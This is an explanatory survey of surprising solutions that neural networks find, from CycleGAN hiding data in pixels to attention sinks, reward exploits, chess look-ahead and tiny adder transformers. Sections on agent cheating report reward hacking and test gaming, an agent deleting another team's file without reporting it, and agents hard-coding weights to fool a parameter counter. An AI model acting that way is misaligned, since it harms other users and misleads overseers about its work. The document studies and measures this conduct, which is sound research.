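Ordinary gradient descent found an unintended channel for information in CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating between two kinds of image. One of its networks turns aerial photographs into street maps, and another turns maps into photographs. Two more networks penalise results that don't look real. Because the training images don't come in matching pairs, CycleGAN also converts each photograph to a map and back, and penalises any difference from the original. The designers hoped that this penalty, called the "cycle-consistency" loss, would make the map represent what was in the photograph.

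A street map leaves out details visible in a photograph, such as the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. The loss nevertheless penalises the second network for failing to restore them. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) noticed in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the network did restore these details. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly in the reconstructed photograph, although that area was plain grey on the map.

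The first network had hidden the missing details in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. If each of a pixel's three colour values can go up by one level, down by one or stay the same, the pixel has 27 possible states and can hold 4.75 bits. A 256 by 256 pixel map could then hold about 39 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph.

Chu and colleagues made the variations visible by increasing local contrast. They then added noise to the map and measured how much the restored photograph changed. Fine-grained noise of 3 levels out of 256 had almost the largest effect possible, while noise that varied smoothly across the image had little. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards faint detail, destroyed the reconstruction. These tests show that the second network relied mainly on the hidden signal rather than the visible map.

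They could also make the second network produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map. The signal needed for this became weaker as training went on, which suggests that training had adapted the second network to decode the faint signals that the first one put in its maps.

The original model produced realistic maps, so *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a recent retelling, oversimplifies when it states that the network hides information instead of learning what the images mean. But the visible translation can be wrong without harming the reconstruction. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) shows a street scene in which CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then restored the car perfectly.

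Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel to store the missing details openly. Bashkirova and colleagues tried to prevent the hiding. In one version, they added faint random noise to each translated image during training to destroy any hidden message. In another, they added a network to distinguish each original image from its reconstruction. They tested both versions on pictures of two simulated actors performing the same actions, where neither actor's images contain much more detail than the other's.

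| Method | Translation error | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| With added noise | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| With the guessing network | 23.6 | 2.4 |

Both methods made the translations more accurate as well as less sensitive, so the hiding had been harming performance on the intended task. The hiding also occurred when the two kinds of image did not differ greatly in detail. Neither method is certain to remove it completely, and the version with the guessing network still hid road markings in street scenes. *StegoGAN* (2024) describes later methods that replace the reconstruction loss with a contrastive one, which rewards the network for matching related content without requiring it to restore every pixel.

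### Attention sinks

Language models make unexpected use of the first token in a text. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. If 100 tokens all score 0, each gets 1% of the weight and the head brings in an average of irrelevant information. If the first token's score rises to 10, it gets 99.6% of the weight. When that token contributes almost nothing to the head's output, the head is effectively switched off.

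Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Many models also have "massive activations", mostly at the same tokens. These are values in a few coordinates of the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than usual. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that earlier researchers had linked the two by 2024 and concluded that massive activations act like built-in constants.

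Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise at the first token in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction. An early MLP layer then produces an output that grows with the square of the vector's component in that direction, which creates the massive activations. In each of the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary had this effect when placed first. Layers near the end of the network cancel the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign.

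In between, the spike affects the model through normalisation. Before each layer reads a vector from the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (3, −2, 1, 2000) and (−1, 4, 2, 2000). Rescaled to length 2, they become (0.003, −0.002, 0.001, 2) and (−0.001, 0.004, 0.002, 2). These are almost identical, so later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the first word is. Attention heads can learn to give that vector a high score.

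*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports the same sequence in Llama-2-7B, where attention to the first token jumps at around layer 2, just as that token's vector becomes very large. But this association doesn't show that sinks need massive activations. To test whether they do, Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one design choice at a time. The table gives some of their results. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and the sink ratio measures how widespread sinks are.

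| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Give each head a gate that responds to the current activations | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Give each head a gate that ignores the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
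| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation nearly eliminated massive activations but left the sinks. Training only on later positions made sinks rare and massive activations ten times larger, so each can occur without the other. The gates provide the best evidence of what sinks are for. A gate lets a head reduce its own output directly. Sinks largely disappeared when the gate could respond to the text, but a fixed gate made little difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate that the architecture lacks, and that it helps some heads concentrate on nearby words.

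Other explanations may also be partly right. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal that sinks stop a deep network from blending its tokens together too much. They also describe a possible benefit of massive activations during training. Every later token that attends to the first one sends a gradient back to it, and these gradients add up. Normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the vector, so a very large vector limits the total. They cite a 2026 experiment in which reducing these gradients by another method suppressed the massive activations but not the sinks.

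Engineers now either accommodate sinks or remove them. Some systems that process very long texts keep the first few tokens in memory after discarding later ones, because the heads still need a sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists gated attention and clipping among the changes that reduce sinks. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks can be removed without making a model worse at predicting text.

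### Image patches as scratch space

Transformers that process images divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Darcet and colleagues reported in 2023 that some patches, mostly in plain areas of background, had unusually large activations. Probes found that these activations held less information about the patch itself, such as its position and pixels, and more about the whole picture. The models appeared to overwrite patches that held little useful detail and use them as scratch space.

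Researchers fixed this by adding a few blank tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any part of the picture. In models trained with registers, the large activations appeared in those tokens, and the patches kept their local information. As with gates and sinks, the workaround disappeared when the architecture included a direct way to do the same thing.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

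Normalisation has another unplanned use at the end of a language model. The model rescales its final vector before the output layer turns it into logits. Some directions in that vector have almost no direct effect on the logits. A neuron that writes only in those directions still changes the logits, because it makes the whole vector longer and the rescaling then shrinks everything else.

For example, suppose the final vector is (3, 1, 0). Normalisation rescales it to length √3. The output layer then uses the first coordinate as the logit for "Paris" and the second as the logit for "Stockholm", and ignores the third. The logits are 1.64 and 0.55, which give "Paris" a probability of 75%. If a neuron adds 6 to the third coordinate before normalisation, the logits become 0.77 and 0.26, and "Paris" remains the most likely answer but its probability falls to 62.5%.

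In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in several language models that regulate confidence mainly through normalisation. They changed the neurons' activations twice, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held fixed. Most of the effect on confidence vanished when the scale was fixed, which shows that it depends on normalisation. An engineer would more likely have added an explicit setting for confidence. Nobody has had to fix this, since lowering confidence when a prediction is uncertain improves the loss.

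### Hardware, architecture or optimiser?

Thompson's circuit depended on the physics of its chip. A mechanism in a neural network does so only if it would stop working on a machine that computed the same equations exactly. OpenAI's linear network would stop working because exact arithmetic would make it linear again, but it depends on a number format that many machines share, not on one particular chip. CycleGAN's hidden messages would still work with exact arithmetic, though they need an image format that preserves faint differences. Attention sinks and confidence neurons follow from the equations for attention and normalisation, so they depend only on the architecture.

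Massive activations are a harder case. In principle, no coordinate of the residual stream is special, because rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match would give the same function. A large feature should therefore be spread over many coordinates, but massive activations are concentrated in a few. One proposed explanation was that keeping large values in their own coordinates might reduce rounding error, since adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits.

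Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used models with 200 million parameters to test whether concentrating large values in a few dimensions protects a model from rounding errors. If it did, spreading those values out or removing them should have made the models worse. They applied random rotations to a trained model, which spread the large values out, and its loss barely changed. They also trained a model with a different random rotation every time a layer read from the residual stream or wrote to it. The large values almost disappeared, and the model performed as well as the original.

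Elhage and colleagues instead suspected Adam, the optimiser commonly used to train transformers. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so it treats the existing coordinates as special even though the network's equations do not. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone rotates the parameters before training and reverses the rotation afterwards. Plain gradient descent would produce the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam would produce a different one.

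Later evidence supports this explanation. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid special coordinates, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers. McClendon and colleagues also found that the choice of coordinates is largely accidental. In three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, the three largest sink coordinates did not overlap. In the run they followed in detail, these coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The size of the activations depends partly on weight decay, which pushes weights towards smaller values during training. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275.

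Apart from the deliberately arranged rounding experiment, none of these networks is known to compute with the physics of its hardware. Their training probably explains much of the contrast with the evolved circuit. Thompson's score came from a measured voltage, so any physical effect that changed the voltage could influence selection. Backpropagation calculates its slopes from equations, so an effect missing from the equations can't contribute to the slopes. Large networks also train and run on many chips, so a trick that works on only one chip is useless. As a similar remedy for evolved circuits, Thompson proposed testing every design on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

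This protection is weaker for searches that work from measured results, such as evolution strategies and reinforcement learning, because they can reward a side effect that nobody has written into an equation. A mechanism can also make a network sensitive to its hardware without using the hardware to compute. To save memory, engineers often store activations in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. If massive activations force those values to cover the range from −1,000 to 1,000, the values are nearly 8 apart, and an ordinary activation of 1 or 2 rounds to zero. McClendon and colleagues describe massive activations as the main obstacle to running models at low precision.

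## What do networks discover when they are trained by reward?

In reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Sometimes that behaviour is a better strategy than people had found, and sometimes it is a reward exploit. The training procedure can't distinguish the two because it uses only the score.

### Strategies people had not found

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of anecdotes by Aaron Dharna, Cong Lu and colleagues, DeepMind researcher David Silver recalls that players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo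 won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

AlphaGo combined neural networks with an explicit search through possible continuations, so the move was not solely the networks' work. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is more informative because researchers could track what it learned over 40 days of playing against itself. It first rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

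A strategy can also work only against certain opponents. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. As Germany, usually a land power, it built fleets and left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, recalls that this was extremely effective because most people playing France did not see a naval Germany as a threat. Zijlstra has adopted some of the program's ideas but still avoids this opening, which could ruin a game if France attacked.

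### Two exploits from StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The designers rewarded the agents for reducing an enemy's hit points or shields, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents learned to spare Protoss units, wait for their shields to recover and then damage them again.

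If each point of damage earns one point of reward, agents will almost inevitably learn to let an enemy's shield recharge so they can attack it again. Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and a shield worth 50. Killing it at once earns 150, while stripping its shield ten times earns 500, and the agents can still kill it afterwards.

In experiments without the extra rewards for damage, the agents learned a second exploit. They left the area in which they controlled their units, and the game then handed the units to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly good. Because scores rose during training, Jakob Foerster and colleagues thought that the agents were learning to fight, until they looked at the battles. They then changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

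The reward measured the wrong thing in the first case. It measured success well enough in the second, but the agents could succeed without learning the skill. Running off the field is much easier to learn than coordinating a team, so the search was likely to find it first.

Networks can also earn reward without doing the task when people judge the results. In a 2017 experiment, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose those in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The network learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

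### What the anecdotes leave out

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them told by the researchers involved. These first-hand accounts are a better record than the versions that usually circulate. But as with the 2020 collection by Lehman and colleagues, the editors were looking for surprises and had no count of the training runs that ended in an ordinary solution.

The collection therefore goes too far when it calls creativity and mischief "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. Its evidence there is that reinforcement learning and evolutionary search both produced simulated robots that moved without using their feet. This shows that different searches can find similar loopholes, but not how often they do.

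Most of the anecdotes also describe only behaviour, and a strange move may have an ordinary cause, such as examining more possible continuations than a person can.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract from the network chess ideas that people did not already have. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares this to finding a needle in a haystack, because a network has so many possible internal representations.

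"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" (Schut et al., 2023) assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find one, it compares the activations for the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with those for a worse sequence from the same position. It then looks for a direction, with as few non-zero coordinates as possible, on which the better sequence always scores higher.

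For example, suppose the better line gives the activations (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 0, 2), while the worse line gives (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 0, 3). Only the first coordinate is higher in the better line at both steps, so the direction is (1, 0, 0). The real problem has far more coordinates, but it is convex, so a computer can find the best answer without getting stuck on one that is only better than those close to it.

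Many such directions could be accidents or already known to players, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet use the concept on the final version's choices in positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the earlier version then chose the right moves in new positions of the same kind.

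The second filter selected for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and found the main directions in each set. They counted a concept as novel if they could rebuild it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. Such a concept is unusual relative to recorded human play, though a strong player might still have thought of it.

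Four leading grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other examples, and then tried a new set. They received no verbal explanation, so they had to work out the concepts from the moves. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

This is good evidence that the network contains chess knowledge that experts can learn, but four players are a small sample. They may have learned AlphaZero's general style or become used to the type of puzzle instead of learning each concept. The method also cannot show how much of the network's knowledge is unfamiliar, because it searches only for directions and discards whatever the earlier version could not learn.

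Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested a chess transformer with 270 million parameters for human concepts such as control of the centre. They could identify these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, whose representations they describe as alien. A simpler possibility is that the deeper layers discard information they no longer need once the network is close to choosing a move.

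### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off its search and studied the network alone. The network proposes a move in a single pass, so it might rely entirely on patterns in the current position. To find out whether it also considers later moves, the researchers chose tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to solve without looking ahead.

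In their first test, researchers patched Leela's activations one square at a time, which is possible because Leela processes each square as a separate token. In one classic attack, White's bishop takes a pawn on h7, the black king takes the bishop, and White's second move brings a knight to g5. If Leela used only the present position to choose the first move, g5 should matter no more than many other squares. But in the puzzles, patching the destination of the player's second move had an unusually large effect on whether Leela chose the right first move.

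Next they found attention heads that carry information between the squares of earlier and later moves. One head carried information from the second move's destination back to the first move's destination, and ablating this link made Leela less likely to choose the correct move. Finally, they trained a probe on the activations that predicted the player's second move correctly 92% of the time on puzzles that Leela solved. The first two tests are stronger evidence than the probe because they intervene on the network.

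Because Jenner and colleagues did not work out the algorithm and followed only one line of play, they could not say whether Leela compares several lines, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela does consider alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The behaviour varied greatly from one position to another.

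The network can find a good line and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the right move seems to emerge in the middle of the network but is not the final choice. It attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. A complete account of Leela must therefore explain how look-ahead combines with simpler rules about which moves usually work.

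Leela's network can do some looking ahead in one pass, which is surprising even though looking ahead is an obvious idea to any chess programmer. Its training helped considerably. The network learns partly by imitating the moves that the full program prefers after a search, so its training examples already contain the results of looking ahead.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can never pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reward alone to train a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one step to the next, to play Sokoban. They gave it no search procedure and no model of how moves change the board, yet it solved more puzzles when they allowed it extra steps of computation before it moved.

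Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent trained by reward to push boxes onto targets. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions mapped the agent's intended route, and this map improved as the network computed for longer. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's activations often made the agent follow a different route. They describe the agent's planning as similar to searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

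In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle. It circled less when given extra computation before its first move, which suggests that the circling gave the network time to plan. The reward did not specify this behaviour, and few engineers would have programmed it.

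The network's design may explain part of the result. It has a grid of activations that matches the board, and it applies the same operations repeatedly, so a plan can spread from square to square. The experiments show that reward can produce planning in a suitable network, but they are weak evidence about networks with a different structure.

### A learning rule that was itself learned

In all these cases, people wrote the rule that turned rewards into changes to the network. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a rule that was itself found by search.

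Most existing rules rely on a value estimate, the total future reward an agent expects, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps after the immediate reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent can learn this value without waiting for the reward. It uses as its target the immediate reward plus 0.9 times its estimate for the next situation. If the immediate reward is 0 and that estimate is 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Learning from one's own later estimate is called bootstrapping.

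An agent in DiscoRL outputs a policy, which it uses to choose actions, and two sets of numbers. One set depends on the situation and the other on both the situation and a possible action, but nobody specifies what either should predict. A second network, called the meta-network, takes in a stretch of the agent's experience and produces targets for the policy and both sets of numbers. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

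Oh and colleagues trained the meta-network by letting many agents learn to play Atari games with the meta-network's current rule. They calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, made the change and repeated the process. The resulting rule outperformed existing rules on the Atari benchmark. It also outperformed several leading methods on benchmarks not used to discover it.

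The unlabelled numbers often spiked shortly before a reward, or before a change in how evenly the agent spread its choices among the possible actions. They also contained more information about large future rewards and this spread than the policy or the value estimate did. They responded to objects on the screen that would matter later, while the policy and the value estimate responded to other objects.

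A value estimate summarises how much reward is coming, while DiscoRL's numbers also help to predict when something important will happen and when the agent will become more or less certain about what to do. The rule still includes a familiar form of bootstrapping, in which the meta-network uses the agent's later predictions to set targets for its earlier ones. Agents performed worse without these later predictions.

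The search was also more constrained than the phrase "discovered algorithm" suggests. Oh and colleagues kept a conventional estimate of the value of each action and considered only rules that set targets for predictions and a policy. The meaning of the new predictions is still a good example of a non-obvious solution, because the researchers had to discover it after training.

### How often do agents cheat?

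Language-model agents now write software and operate computers, and developers often train them by rewarding completed tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design these tasks carefully to prevent reward exploits. Current rates of these exploits are easier to find than rates of surprising strategies in games.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table gives some of the results.

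| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise.

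Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than reward exploits. It also includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, ignoring a limit that any colleague would have understood, and finished without reporting this.

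The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating differently, as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to look for cheating in the agent's reasoning and behaviour, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting loopholes and using software to detect when an agent uses them. This count is reliable, but it excludes any other loopholes the agent finds.

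The rate also depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A model's score on Gray Swan's scenarios would therefore not necessarily carry over to a team of agents that share their work.

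These figures describe finished models, after developers have tried to remove the behaviour, and a model may have learned to cheat from text as well as from reward. They therefore don't measure how often reward training produces an exploit. A more direct comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. On identical tasks, R1-Zero exploits loopholes much more often than V3. This suggests that reward training can make cheating considerably more common, though the low rates for the newest OpenAI models show that it need not stay common in the finished product.

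## What solutions appear when a network has very few parameters?

A researcher can read every number in a network with a few hundred weights. Some people have therefore shrunk networks to see how they work, while others have done it to win a contest.

### Binary addition without logic gates

Casey Primozic's *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (2023) describes a network that adds two eight-bit binary numbers and drops any carry beyond the eighth bit. Primozic expected it to imitate a computer's adder circuit, which uses logic gates to add one pair of bits at a time and passes any carry to the next pair. In a sum such as 11111111 + 00000001, the carry travels through all eight places, so Primozic thought the network might need at least eight layers.

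Primozic began with a network of thousands of parameters, too many to make sense of, and removed layers and units until 422 parameters remained. Some training runs still produced a network that gave the correct output for every pair of inputs, though success depended more on lucky starting weights than it had with the larger network.

Many of the weights were close to round values such as 0.5 and −0.25. Primozic rounded these several times during training and let the other weights adjust, and a pattern emerged in the first layer. Each unit's weights doubled from one bit to the next and were mostly the same for both input numbers. A digital-to-analogue converter, which turns a stored audio file into a voltage, weights its input bits in the same way. This weighting means a unit can receive the sum of the two numbers as a single quantity, without any carrying.

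The unit's activation function then turns that quantity into a wave. For three-bit numbers, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so 011 + 001 gives 3 + 1 = 4. The leftmost bit of the answer should be 0 for totals from 0 to 3, 1 for totals from 4 to 7, 0 again from 8 to 11, and so on. A wave with a period of 8 produces this pattern directly. The middle bit needs a period of 4 and the last bit a period of 2. Totals above 7 wrap round automatically because the waves repeat, as in the Clock method for modular addition. The later layers combine the waves and flatten them towards −1 and 1.

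Primozic's choices made this solution more likely. The first layer used Ameo, an activation function that Primozic had designed for binary logic and whose graph looks like one period of a flattened sine wave. Replacing it with an ordinary sine gave nearly the same solution. The rounding must also have made the weights tidier than training alone would have. The solution surprised Primozic, but it is weak evidence about what a network of ReLUs would do.

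### The smallest transformer that can add

In early 2026 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the task to everyone as a contest called AdderBoard.

An AdderBoard entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The network must contain an attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code around it may not do any of the adding. The parameter count includes each shared weight once and leaves out fixed wave patterns that mark each token's position. AdderBoard ranks trained networks separately from hand-coded ones, whose weights a person or an AI system works out directly. The table shows some of the steps in the trained category.

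| Parameters | Main idea |
|---|---|
| 6,080 | Claude Code's two-layer network |
| 1,644 | Codex treats each pair of digits as one token |
| 777 | The same weights read digits in and write them out |
| 311 | Each large matrix is a product of two thinner ones |
| 62 | The ten digits lie on an arc of a circle |
| 57 | One matrix does three jobs |

The 57-parameter network dates from March 2026 and appears to be the smallest trained one. The hand-coded record has fallen much further, from about 200 parameters to 10 by the spring and 5 in October. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed the 5-parameter network from the rules alone, in eight minutes and for $1.05. The network got all 10,010 sums right on each of three test sets.

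The network takes the lowest digits first and produces each digit of the answer as follows.

1. One attention head averages the two digits in the current column. Multiplying by 2 gives their sum, s.
2. Another head compares the two digits in the previous column with the answer digit already written there. The sum of the two digits minus the answer digit is 9 or 10 if that column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it did not. A cutoff between these values gives the carry, c.
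3. The logit for each digit k is cos(2π(s + c − k)/10).

In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, and the cosine is largest for k = 5, so the units digit is 5. For the next column, the network subtracts 5 from 15 and gets 10, which means there is a carry, and 4 + 3 + 1 gives 8. The formula is the same as in the Clock, with one circle of ten positions. A single circle was too sensitive to noise when there were 113 possible answers, but it is enough for ten, because the right digit scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.81.

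The count of five depends on what counts as a parameter. In a later session, Ganesan's agents got down to "one parameter" by writing the other four weights into the program as constants, and told the operator that a human reviewer might object. This was a reward exploit, because the score came from a program that counted parameters. A stricter counter returned the total to five. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, by the designer of another entry, counts the same network as 95 parameters if every non-zero number is included and as 36 if simple copying is not counted. The rules of a rival contest run by the investment firm Paradigm, *About the Addition Competition*, also count values that training never changes.

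### Inside the 57-parameter network

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes how the trained record-holder works. Its residual stream has five dimensions, two for the digit and three for the position. Three parameters (a radius, a starting angle and a spacing) place the ten digits on an arc of about 69 degrees. The position values are fixed, so they add no parameters.

Thirteen parameters control which tokens the single attention head attends to. The head compares a vector from the current token with a vector from another token. The network computes both vectors with the same 12 weights, then rotates one of them by a learned angle of 28 degrees. Without that rotation, any two positions would match equally well in both directions, but the head has to attend from an answer digit back to the digits the network is adding.

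The attention head brings in information about those digits, and a two-unit MLP handles the carry. A version with one unit predicted only about 60% of the tokens correctly.

The oddest part is a matrix of ten weights that does three jobs. It prepares the digits for the attention head to move, writes the MLP's result into the residual stream, and helps to turn the final vector into logits. In a larger network that learned separate weights for the head and the logits, the two matrices were not at all alike, which suggested that sharing one matrix would fail. Sharing worked because training produced a different solution that suited the shared weights. A programmer would avoid this design because changing the matrix for one job would disturb the other two.

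How the network carries is less clear. On an arc, 9 and 0 are at opposite ends, so the network can't get from one to the other by turning a little further, as Ganesan's can. Zarechnev first says the network predicts carries by looking ahead at the input digits, arguing that a single layer cannot chain carries through its earlier outputs. But this network also writes the lowest digit first, so it has access to the previous answer digit, and the 5-parameter design shows that this is enough for carrying. Zarechnev later writes that sharing the ten weights led the network to carry through its previous outputs after all. Patching one answer digit and watching the next carry would help settle this.

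Long chains of carries, as in 9999999999 + 1, are very rare among random sums, so Zarechnev helped training along by making 80% of the early examples rich in carries, then gradually removing the extra ones. All three runs with this scheme succeeded at 74 parameters, whereas about one run in ten had succeeded at 75 parameters with an earlier scheme. For the 57-parameter version, Zarechnev lists one successful random seed.

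People, working with Claude, also supplied much of the design. Zarechnev looked for waste in each trained network and removed it from the next. One version placed the digits on an ellipse, and training made its two radii equal to within 0.5%, so the next version used a circle and saved a parameter. Nobody could plan these steps far ahead. For example, using one set of rescaling weights throughout the network failed at 170 parameters but worked at 74. The final mechanism therefore came from searching over architectures as well as weights.

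### What can exist and what training can find

Zarechnev compared the 57-parameter trained network with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 parameters and estimated that a learned solution needs about 1.4 times as many parameters as a hand-coded one. The trained network has more than 11 times as many parameters as the 5-parameter network, so a transformer can evidently represent much smaller solutions than training has found.

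That ratio shouldn't be read as a law about training. Several entrants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, which looked like a limit until better training data and more parameter sharing reduced the count to 57. The 5 and the 57 also measure different things. Ganesan's layout puts matching digits of the two numbers and the answer exactly 11 places apart, so a fixed wave with a period of 11 lines them up without adding parameters. Much of the solution is in the layout and the form of the equations, which the parameter count doesn't include.

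Some hand-coded solutions look out of reach for ordinary training. The 36-parameter network in *Building a Minimal Transformer* adds numbers without carrying. Its attention multiplies each digit by a power of ten and holds the entire sum as one number. To choose the next digit, the network takes what remains after the digits already written and picks the digit that is closest to it after adding 0.5. If the sum is 87, it compares 8.7 with 0.5, 1.5 and so on, and picks 8 because 8.5 is nearest. The network needs 64-bit numbers because one activation must hold 11 decimal digits, and ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven. Its designer doubts that training could find this solution, partly because the enormous logits would make training unstable and partly because almost nobody trains at that precision.

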